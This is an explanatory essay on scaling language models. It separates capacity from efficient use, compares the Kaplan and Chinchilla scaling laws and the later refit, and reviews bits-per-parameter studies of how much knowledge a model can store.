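# Scaling Language Models: Capacity, Its Efficient Use, and Whether Scaling Is Reaching Its Limits

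## What scaling, capacity and efficient use mean

A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the values of the parameters, and the model's size is the number of parameters it has. The network takes in and produces text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word.

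Since 2020, developers have improved language models largely by scaling them up, which means using more parameters, more training text and more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes). Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives about 4 × 10²¹ operations for OpenAI's GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a roughly seventyfold increase each time. Some critics argue that scale is not the main route to better AI, because it only increases a model's capacity, or what the model could do, while training methods, data and reasoning determine how much of that capacity is used. This criticism is hard to assess as stated, because "scale", "capacity" and "main route" each have more than one meaning.

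### How developers train and run a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a model called a base model.

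Developers track pretraining by its loss, the model's average error in predicting tokens in text kept out of training. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of that probability. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which in this case is 4, the same as for a uniform guess among four tokens. Lower is better for both. A scaling law is a fitted formula for loss as a function of model size, amount of training text or training compute.

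Models go through a second stage of training after pretraining, called post-training. It includes further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article from the AI company Anthropic, that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training, even though this stage is where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore be very different to use.

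Inference compute is the computing power that a finished model needs to answer a question. It grows with the number of tokens the model writes, and reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, need a lot of it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) puts the whole bill in one line. Leaving out constant factors, total compute is about

N × D + post-training + d × N × I,

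where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of questions people put to the model and I the number of steps it takes per answer. N appears twice, so a larger model costs more to train and also more to run, every time anyone uses it.

"Scale" on its own usually refers to the N × D part, meaning parameters, pretraining text and pretraining compute. But developers also scale up reinforcement learning and inference, and someone who no longer expects much from bigger pretraining runs may still be enthusiastic about scaling those.

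### Three claims about scale

People who say that scaling works, or that it has stopped working, may have any of these claims in mind:

- More scale still helps. Other things equal, a bigger model trained on more text comes out better.
- More scale is the main route. It contributes most of the gains.
- More scale is enough by itself. Developers need no further ideas to reach the goal, which is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches people across the board.

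The claim that scale is enough is different from the claim that it is the main route. Scale could be enough by itself, given decades and unlimited money, even if better methods produced most of the progress in practice. It could also be the main route and still never be enough. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's first reasoning models, criticizes this confusion. It argues that scaling "works" only in the sense that loss continues to fall, and that whether falling loss leads to AGI is a separate question. The essay finds the same confusion among sceptics, some of whom doubt that loss will keep falling while others doubt what people claim will follow from it. A base model needs reinforcement learning before it is much use to anyone, which is evidence against the claim that scale is enough but not against the claim that scale helps.

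The phrase "main route" also has two possible meanings. It may refer to scale's share of past gains, which is how much of the improvement between two models released some years apart came from scale. Or it may refer to the return on further spending, which depends on where another hundred million dollars would add the most ability.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) scored reasoning models with public parameters on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that the research group Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks. With the base model's perplexity held fixed, scores still rose 52% as fast as the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%), so roughly half of the progress did not need a better base model. Some of that half came from compute that developers spent on reinforcement learning, and scale does not account for all of the other half,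 because better data and methods also lower perplexity.

The share also varies by company and period. OpenAI has published its pretraining losses, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little change in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On that reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved a lot again from GPT-5.3 onwards, so someone judging scaling in late 2025 would have reached quite a different conclusion a year later.

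The return on the next unit of spending depends on prices. Suppose a model has so many users that running it makes up most of the bill. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* calculates that ten times the pretraining compute would then raise the total cost only about threefold, because the parameter count, and with it the cost of each answer, grows by roughly a factor of three. Ten times as much inference per answer would raise the total nearly tenfold. For a model with few users, longer answers are the cheaper option. The best route can therefore differ between two companies with the same technology, or between two years at one company. A route that produced a large share of past gains won't necessarily give a high return now, because a developer who has put everything into one route has usually missed easy improvements on the others.

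### What a network can hold and what it can work out

Capacity is what a network of a given size could do under the best possible training, such as how much knowledge it could store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained models on controlled collections of facts, such as "the capital of the USA is Washington D.C.", and estimated how much the models retained. They found a limit of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a network of 10 billion parameters could store about 20 billion bits, or 2.5 gigabytes.

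Capacity might also refer to computation, meaning the problems a network can work through rather than the facts it can recall. The two kinds of capacity often grow together, but not always. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes capacity as having two dimensions, the number of parameters and the compute per example. Mixture-of-experts models separate these by using only some of their parameters on each token, so they can have room for many facts while doing comparatively little arithmetic per token.

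*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how computing ability grows with model size. In the study, five related models added up lists of numbers, and their success fell exponentially as the lists grew longer. The characteristic length, which sets how fast success declines, was about 26 numbers for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and about 364 for the largest, with 70 billion. This is a fourteenfold increase in length for a 47-fold increase in parameters, or a factor of about 1.6 for each doubling of size. These results measure what trained models did, so they give only a lower bound on the models' capacity.

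"Efficient use" is looser still, and writers on the subject mean at least four things by it.

One meaning of efficient use is how much of its storage capacity a network fills. A model that can store 20 billion bits may hold far fewer if it was trained on too little text or on low-quality text.

Efficient use can also mean how much a model learns per unit of training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from more than 200 evaluations that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a wide uncertainty range of 2 to 22 months. Researchers often account for such gains by multiplying actual compute by an efficiency factor, and call the result effective compute. Using a model's full capacity can conflict with using compute efficiently. Training a small model on more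 and more text fills more of its capacity, but it probably learns less from each additional unit of compute than a larger model would.

A third meaning is how much of a base model's ability shows on tasks. Bringing out existing ability, by prompting or further training, is called elicitation. Pachocki (2026) takes this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing that the various other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agrees with the critics of scale that potential and its use are different things, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the potential is what to watch.

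A model can have an ability that its test results don't show. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that on 115 of 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, models of up to 10 billion parameters beat models of 70 billion or more, by 66.1% to 41.5%. The size of that gap may be misleading, since the researchers selected these problems because the small models did better on them. It may be more informative that they make up only 7.7% of the total.

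The last meaning is how few tokens an answer needs, and the evidence on this conflicts. Laber and colleagues found that larger models solved longer problems but did not reach their correct answers in systematically fewer tokens. In *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025), however, accuracy rose with size and token use fell across three models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the same reinforcement learning. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Adding up a list takes a step for every number on it, so even a more capable model can skip little. Laber and colleagues also counted only correct answers. An average over all answers makes the larger model look more efficient if wrong answers tend to be longer, because it gives fewer of them.

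### The argument, premise by premise

With these meanings separated, the case against scale as the main route looks like this:

1. Scale enlarges a model's capacity.
2. Models of equal scale can differ widely in ability.
3. So scale alone does not fix ability.
4. So scale is not the main route to more able models.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. If each parameter can store only so much, more parameters mean more room, almost by definition. But the extra room might not matter if a small model could catch up by training on more text. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tests this by asking whether a small model trained on unlimited text would reach a lower loss than a larger model reached on a limited budget. If not, only more parameters will close the gap. The paper argues that the usual form of scaling laws already implies gaps that data cannot close. Its experiments on an artificial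 mixture of tasks suggest that this happens because neurons in small networks go to the frequent or simple tasks at the expense of the rest. This mechanism is plausible for models trained on internet text, though the experiments did not use such data.

Premise 2 has good support, but "equal scale" can mean equal parameters or equal training compute. Hooker points out in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that Llama-3 8B and Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters each, outperform Falcon 180B and BLOOM 176B, which have more than twenty times as many. However, training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much text as a 176-billion-parameter model uses as much compute. Comparing models by parameter count alone can therefore attribute to better methods a gain that came partly from more compute.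 Even when parameters and training data are both fixed, developers still have to choose the model's shape. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) examines how best to divide a given number of parameters between a network's width and depth.

Step 3 follows from premise 2 and is hard to dispute. It is also a modest claim, because hardly anyone who builds these systems believes that parameter count alone determines how capable they are.

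Step 4 does not follow, because "main" is a claim about quantities and the earlier steps contain none. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's ability depends on scale multiplied by efficiency, and that over some period scale grew 70-fold and efficiency 10-fold, for a combined factor of 700. In logarithms, the natural way to divide up a product, scale supplied 65% of the gain. If the two figures were swapped, steps 1 to 3 would still be true, but scale would have supplied 35%.

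Without logarithms, the share of the gain credited to scale depends on which factor is raised first. If scale is raised first, the product goes from 1 to 70, and raising efficiency then takes it to 700, so scale seems to have added 69 of the total gain of 699. If efficiency is raised first, the product goes from 1 to 10, and scale then seems to have added 690.

If the effects of methods and scale do multiply, better methods also make scale more valuable, because each added unit of compute then improves the model more. Rapid progress in methods would then be a reason to build larger models as well as an alternative to building them. Scale can also make training more efficient per token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, restates a 2020 finding that larger models reach a given loss after fewer training tokens than smaller ones, although each token requires more arithmetic in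 a larger model. Real effects need not multiply this neatly. Some methods may help small models but lose their benefit in large ones, and others may help only at large scale, in which case the gains can't be divided cleanly between methods and scale.

The argument is missing a premise. Its conclusion follows if efficiency has contributed more than scale to past gains, or if the next unit of spending increases ability more through efficiency than through scale. Both premises can be tested by measurement, and one could be true while the other is false.

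### Three invented models

An example with made-up numbers shows how easily a comparison can mislead. It assumes that a model can store at most 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, and uses the amount stored as a crude measure of ability to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Model | Parameters | Room for | Share filled | Stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, well trained | 10 billion | 20 billion bits | 90% | 18 billion bits |
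| Large, badly trained | 100 billion | 200 billion bits | 5% | 10 billion bits |
| Large, well trained | 100 billion | 200 billion bits | 90% | 180 billion bits |

The small model beats the large, badly trained one, but they differ in both size and training, so comparing them doesn't show how much either contributes. The two large models differ only in training, which accounts for a factor of 18. Size alone accounts for a factor of 10 between the two well-trained models, so on these numbers training matters somewhat more.

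If the badly trained model fills half of its capacity instead of a twentieth, it stores 100 billion bits. Good training then multiplies that amount by only 1.8, while greater size still multiplies it by 10. Scale now contributes far more than training, although it increases capacity by the same amount as before and still does not determine ability by itself.

The best next step also depends on how full the model already is. The large model that is 5% full needs better training before its owner buys more chips. For the one that is 90% full, better training can increase the amount stored by at most a ninth, and any further increase requires more parameters. No comparable limit is known for the other kinds of efficiency, which are how much a model learns per unit of compute and how much of what it has learned it can apply to a hard problem.

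## What scaling laws predict and what they hold fixed

Researchers measure how much a model learns per unit of training compute mainly by fitting scaling laws. At the AI company DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the form that most later work uses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants, which researchers estimate from many training runs. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

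E is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect predictor could not know which of several sensible words a writer will choose next, so some error remains no matter how large the model is. Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text, meaning its inherent unpredictability. Under their fit, an ideal model would still have a perplexity of about 5.4.

The second term is the extra loss from using a finite network, even a perfectly trained one. The third is the extra loss from training that network on a finite amount of text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares network size and the amount of text to a telescope's aperture and exposure time. A wider aperture and a longer exposure both resolve finer detail, and various combinations of them can produce a good image.

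Each of these terms is a power law, so every doubling shrinks it by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about 21%, and doubling the text cuts the third by about 18%. Neither change affects the other term, so a developer who increases only the parameters or only the text will eventually gain almost nothing from further increases.

### Two laws that disagreed

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, had fitted simpler laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When nothing else was the bottleneck, loss fell in proportion to N^−0.076, D^−0.095 or C^−0.050, where C is training compute. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. They knew that loss must flatten out above zero, but saw no sign of this in their data and left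 E out of the formulas.

Developers had to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and with C fixed a model twice as large gets half as much text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most new compute should go into size, with N growing as C^0.73. Given ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text, stopping training well before the loss levelled off. This split favours size even though the exponent for data is larger, which *Agentic Large Language Models* points out seems contradictory. The exponents describe the effect of each resource when the other is plentiful, whereas a fixed budget forces a trade between the two, and larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

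Developers broadly followed the advice. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance between model size and amount of training text in three ways. First, they trained each of a set of model sizes for several lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and estimated the size that minimized loss for each budget. Third, they fitted the formula above to all the runs. The best model size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively. Model size and the amount of training text should therefore grow at roughly the same rate, about threefold each for ten times the compute.

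Part of the disagreement may come from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the earlier study used one schedule for all its models and took losses from partway through it. Loss is higher partway through a schedule than at the end of a run planned to finish at that point, so short runs looked worse than they were. A small compute budget allows only short runs or small models, so the earlier study probably underestimated the best model size at small budgets and overestimated how steeply that size grows with budget.

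The two groups also counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a network 6 layers deep and 512 numbers wide has about 26 million parameters in the table and 19 million outside it. A network 48 layers deep and 1,600 numbers wide has about 80 million in the table and 1.5 billion outside it. The second network is 35 times as large as the first if the table is counted and 78 times as large if it isn't, so leaving the table out exaggerates how fast size grows.

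*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) has a section on reconciling the two laws. According to *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (DeepTech深科技, 2026), a Chinese-language account of that essay, Weng draws on Pearce and Song, who found in 2024 that the two laws largely agree once the embedding table is counted. The 2020 result then looks like a local approximation that holds for small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2024 study, in which Porian and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the embedding table, the length of the learning rate's initial warm-up, and a failure to retune settings for each model size.

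### The same compute, used worse and better

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law against Gopher, DeepMind's own model. Their methods put the best size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained a model at the top of that range, Chinchilla, on far more text. With the published constants, the formula gives these losses:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
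| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's loss from limited text was almost five times its loss from limited size, so its developers had put much of their compute into size when increasing it further could lower the loss only a little. Chinchilla's smaller size raised the loss by 0.03, but its additional text lowered it by 0.09. Chinchilla used about 17% more compute than Gopher by the 6ND rule, though Hoffmann and colleagues count the two budgets as equal. According to the formula, the extra compute would explain only about an eighth of the difference in loss between the two models.

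Chinchilla outscored Gopher on benchmarks by more than the difference in loss might suggest. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, the scores were 65.1% and 54.4%. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took less compute to run. The two models also differed in a few other respects, including the training algorithm and the mix of text, so the balance of size and text may not explain all of the improvement. The comparison also included only one pair of large runs.

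This comparison is better evidence that models of equal scale can differ in ability than comparisons by parameter count, because the models used about the same training compute. It doesn't clearly favour methods over scale, though, because Hoffmann and colleagues mostly shifted compute from parameters to training text, and both are kinds of scale.

### One law for each recipe

The constants in a scaling law come from training runs that share a recipe, which includes the architecture, training algorithm, mix of text and tokenizer. Adding parameters or text moves a model along the curve for that recipe. A new recipe has its own curve, with different constants, exponents or both.

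If cleaner text halved B, for example, the gain would be the same as from using about twelve times as much text, since 2^(1/0.28) is about 12. This multiplier would be the same for small and large runs. If a new method raised the exponent b instead, its benefit would grow with every added token, and a test on small models would understate it.

Changes in E are harder to interpret. A different tokenizer or test text changes how much there is to predict, so losses from different setups are not directly comparable. The fitted E may also include errors that a different recipe could remove but more parameters and text can't.

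Older evidence suggests that most changes affect the constants. DeepTech深科技 describes a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues that covered translation, image classification, language modelling and speech recognition. In that study, the task mostly determined the exponent, and changing the architecture mainly moved the whole curve up or down. Kaplan and colleagues found that even the network's shape mattered little. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

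More recent work gives more weight to methods whose benefits depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts compute by a factor of 1.1 on a small run and by a factor of 4 on a run 100,000 times larger.

A scaling law is fitted to training runs that differ in scale but use the same methods. It predicts how much more scale would improve performance if methods did not change, but it cannot show how much of past progress came from scale and how much from better methods.

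### How poor the returns are

In *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the 2020 exponents to argue that scaling yields very little improvement. If loss falls as C^−0.050, where C is compute, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of the improvement, so halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times more compute. Halving it by adding only text takes about 1,500 times more text, and halving it by adding only parameters takes about 9,000 times more parameters, provided that nothing else is a bottleneck.

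This is hard to see on the familiar charts because both axes are logarithmic, which makes a very shallow power law look like steady progress. Ord also argues that better algorithms have only divided the compute required by a constant factor, about three each year on the estimate he uses, and have not improved the exponent.

Projections for tasks have looked similar. An older analysis by CSET, Georgetown University's policy research centre, projected that increasing spending from $10 million to $100 million would raise the pass rate for AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%. Spending a billion dollars would raise it to about 80%, and a trillion to only 90%. Record pass rates were already higher than those figures at the time of the analysis, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

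Ord's arithmetic is right, but the figure of a million depends on a formula with no floor. With a floor (E) of 1.69, compute can reduce only 0.25 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, so no amount of compute could halve the total. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* notes that leaving out the floor biased the early exponents. In the later formula, with size and text in balance, the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−ab/(a + b)), which is about C^−0.15. Halving that part takes about 90 times more compute. A seventyfold increase, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would remove just under half of it if the recipe stayed the same.

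A factor of 90 is far smaller than a factor of a million, but the returns still diminish steeply. The next halving takes another factor of 90 and removes half as much loss.

How large an improvement looks also depends on the metric. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles accuracy. In one of his examples, loss falls from 6 to 3, which means perplexity falls from about 400 to about 20. That looks like much more than a doubling. Neither metric measures usefulness, and there is no special reason to prefer either.

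Small reductions in loss can also go with large gains in ability. Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 3% below Gopher's, but Chinchilla made about a fifth fewer errors on MMLU. This one comparison doesn't show how reliably lower loss translates into ability. CSET similarly argues that a modest gain in performance may "unlock" a valuable or dangerous capability.

Ord accepts much of this. He thinks scaling has worked because spending had so much room to grow and because the possible rewards are large enough to justify enormous costs. His argument is best read as one about cost, namely that progress by scale alone needs resources to keep multiplying and slows when they stop multiplying.

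### Why the curves might be power laws

Power laws in machine learning predate language models. DeepTech深科技 traces them to a 1992 theoretical paper by Amari and colleagues, which derived power-law learning curves for several kinds of learning problem. Researchers still don't agree on why power laws fit language models so well, but many proposed explanations start from the fact that a few things in language are very common and a great many are rare.

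Suppose, as a simplification, that predicting text draws on a long list of facts and patterns, and that the kth most common one comes up with frequency proportional to 1/k^1.34. Suppose also that a network learns the most common ones first, and that the number it can learn is proportional to its size. A network that has learned the first n items still gets the rest wrong, and their total frequency is proportional to 1/n^0.34. Each doubling of the network therefore removes about 21% of the remaining error, as in the published fit. Returns diminish because the items added by each doubling come up less often than the ones already learned.

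*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) works out a case of this kind in full. Its toy model predicts each word from the previous word alone, through a bottleneck whose width stands in for the size of a network. The error splits into a part due to the narrow bottleneck and a part due to limited text, resembling the separate terms for size and text in the empirical law. More text alone cannot remove the first part. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text.

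The toy model is very different from a modern network, and word frequencies are probably not the whole explanation. Earlier theories of this type produce their cleanest power laws when the frequency of the kth most common word falls faster than 1/k. Enoch and Dohmatob measured exponents of about 0.94 in their two collections, which means the frequencies fall slightly more slowly than 1/k.

Similar curves also follow from theories based on the limited number of training steps or the limited amount of text, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart is weak evidence about what constrains a model. These theories also don't imply that the line continues forever. In a model by Maloney and colleagues, which Enoch and Dohmatob discuss, the power law stops holding once the network has used up the finite range of structure in its data.

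### How far to trust a fit

Developers use scaling laws to plan training runs they can afford only once, so a law's accuracy matters most for runs larger than those it was fitted to. Chinchilla succeeded here, because its fixed-budget experiments used up to 3 × 10²¹ operations and the resulting advice worked at nearly 200 times that amount.

The constants have held up less well. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla formula and found errors in the original procedure. According to DeepTech深科技, the fitting program averaged the error over all runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the program stopped too early. Rounding in the published figures added to the problem. The refit gives E ≈ 1.82, A ≈ 482 and B ≈ 2,085, with exponents of about 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for the amount of training text. Repeating the same calculations with both sets of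 constants shows which conclusions hold under both.

| | Original fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher's predicted loss | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Loss with unlimited parameters and 300 billion tokens | 1.941 | 1.949 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter at Gopher's compute | about 90 | about 18 |
| Compute a balanced run needs to match Gopher | about 1/4 of Gopher's | about 1/2 of Gopher's |
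| Increase in compute that halves the reducible loss | about 90-fold | about 50-fold |

The two fits predict losses within 0.04 of each other for the models that DeepMind trained. But their estimates of the best ratio of text to parameters differ fivefold, and their estimates of the compute a balanced run needs to match Gopher differ twofold. Under the original constants, no network trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, however large, though a large enough one would beat it under the refit.

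The main advice is now better supported, since about 18 tokens per parameter is close to Chinchilla's ratio of 20 and to what Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods recommend. It still applies only to text the model has not seen before. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates that the best model size for text seen many times is about 7,000 times larger than the Chinchilla rule gives.

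Lourie and colleagues studied how such errors arise by fitting laws to very small models, of 4 to 34 million parameters. The search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, mattered most. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. The share of random combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If the small models are badly tuned, their measured losses are too high, which distorts every prediction for larger models.

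Long extrapolations were unreliable even with careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law separately to several samples of 128 runs each. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it because their estimates of the irreducible loss differed widely. Small runs have so much reducible loss that the irreducible loss barely affects their results, but it almost entirely determines the predictions for very large models.

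The assumption about the floor can reverse a comparison between two recipes. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a network's normalization layers, which keep its internal numbers in a workable range. Placing them before each block of computation gave better results at the sizes they tested. That design kept its lead in extrapolations that assumed a common floor, but the curves eventually crossed when each design had its own. They preferred the first design, partly because it led near the data, where the fits were most reliable.

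The same weakness affects arguments about whether scaling is close to its limits. The amount of loss that scaling can still remove depends on E, and a fit usually cannot determine E precisely until the curve has begun to flatten.

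## How much a network can store and how much of that it uses

A loss that is higher than hoped can mean either that the network is too small or that training has used only part of its capacity. Researchers can tell which if they know exactly how much information the training text contains, and the easiest way to know that is to generate the text from invented facts.

### Counting stored facts

Allen-Zhu and Li got their figure of 2 bits per parameter by training networks from scratch only on short English biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun, and used a stock of sentence templates to turn these details into a biography. Picking one university out of 300 takes about 8.2 bits, and all six details together take 47.6 bits per person.

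The amount a network has stored follows from its loss on the tokens that state facts. Blind guessing gives the right university a probability of 1/300, which is about 8.2 bits short of certainty. A network that gives it a probability of 1/2 is one bit short, so it has stored about 7.2 bits. Adding up the stored bits over all the people and facts, including the names, and dividing by the number of parameters gives the bits per parameter. Since the facts are random, no network could reach the same accuracy with less information in its parameters.

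The networks had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. With enough training, the best ones stored at least 2 bits per parameter at every size, and none stored more than 2.3. Whether a network was deep or wide made little difference.

At this rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Their estimate assumes that the roughly 20 billion words in those sources contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each on average, which they did not measure. A model of this size is 14 times the size of the largest one they tested.

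The networks needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored only about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of the fact during training, so a single pass over Wikipedia might include 1,000 exposures to the capital of the United States, in different words.

Other text in the training mix can do far more damage. In one experiment, seven eighths of the tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the networks learned almost nothing about them. When the networks saw each useful fact 100 times, this junk text cut the useful knowledge they stored by a factor of about 20. When the junk text instead repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people, it caused no loss. The damage therefore seems to come from the large number of facts too rare to learn, rather than from the small share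 of useful text.

Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss in capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token works like a web address at the top of a page. Training doesn't label the text after the token as good, but the facts in it are repeated, and the network learns to store them first.

Applied to a 7-billion-parameter model, these ratios give the following amounts of useful knowledge:

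| Exposures per useful fact | Other text | Useful text marked? | Bits stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | no | 14 billion |
| 100 | none | no | 7 billion |
| 100 | seven eighths junk | no | 0.35 billion |
| 100 | seven eighths junk | yes | 3.5 billion |
| 300 | seven eighths junk | no | 2.3 billion |
| 300 | seven eighths junk | yes | 7 billion |

The same network can store 40 times more in the best case than in the worst, which strongly supports the premise that models of equal size can differ widely. But only some of this difference is due to better methods. Raising the exposures from 100 to 1,000 takes ten times the training compute, which is a form of scale. The marker is a much purer example of a better method, since it lets the network store ten times as much with almost no extra compute.

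Leaving capacity unused can also make sense. A developer who wants to store 14 billion bits could train a 7-billion-parameter network with 1,000 exposures or a 14-billion-parameter network with 100. The larger network needs twice the compute per token but only a tenth of the tokens, so training it takes a fifth of the compute. However, it would use only half its capacity and cost more to run.

Differences in architecture mattered mainly when training was short, because they affected how fast a network stored facts much more than how many it could hold. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, Allen-Zhu and Li could remove the feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the main store of facts, without changing the number of bits stored per parameter. With 100 exposures, removing those layers cut storage by a factor of more than 1.5, and the LLaMA architecture stored about 1.3 times less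 than GPT-2's.

A network can store as much as it has room for and still do badly on a test of what it contains. When each biography had only one fixed wording, the networks stored almost as much as before, but even after further training on questions and answers, they could use almost none of it to answer questions. They could use most of the stored facts when the wording varied.

### Why another method finds 3.6 bits

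Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of tokens. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 704 bits. A network that has memorised a string predicts it well, so its predictions can be used to encode the string in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount memorised. The total memorised rose with the number of strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model would hold about 25 billion bits.

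The higher figure most likely comes from the difference in training material. Every token of a random string counts as stored information. A network trained on biographies also has to learn English and to connect differently worded sentences with the same fact, but Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts. Quantization, which means rounding the parameters to fewer bits, can't explain the gap. Morris and colleagues describe the lower figure as an estimate made by quantization, but Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits in networks they had not rounded. Both figures are lower bounds, since networks trained another way might store more.

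Morris and colleagues also trained networks on ordinary text, where a network can learn general patterns as well as memorise. To measure memorisation, they subtracted whatever a reference model that predicts the language well in general could already predict, and counted only the information about particular training passages. Networks memorised passages until they reached their capacity. When trained on still more text, they memorised less and predicted new text better. One explanation the researchers mention is that a network without room to store passages separately has to share information between them, which produces general rules.

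Modern models are trained on far more data than they could memorise. A model with 8 billion parameters could memorise about 29 billion bits, but developers have trained models of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves room for about 0.002 bits per token. Nearly everything useful in such a model must therefore be either a general pattern or a fact that appeared many times in the data. This makes bits per parameter a good measure of how many facts a network can hold, but not of its overall ability.

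In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026; not the Li of the biography experiments) looked for the same limit in released models, using a benchmark of 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. The questions range from well-known facts to the founding years of minor institutions and the specialities of little-cited researchers. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy.

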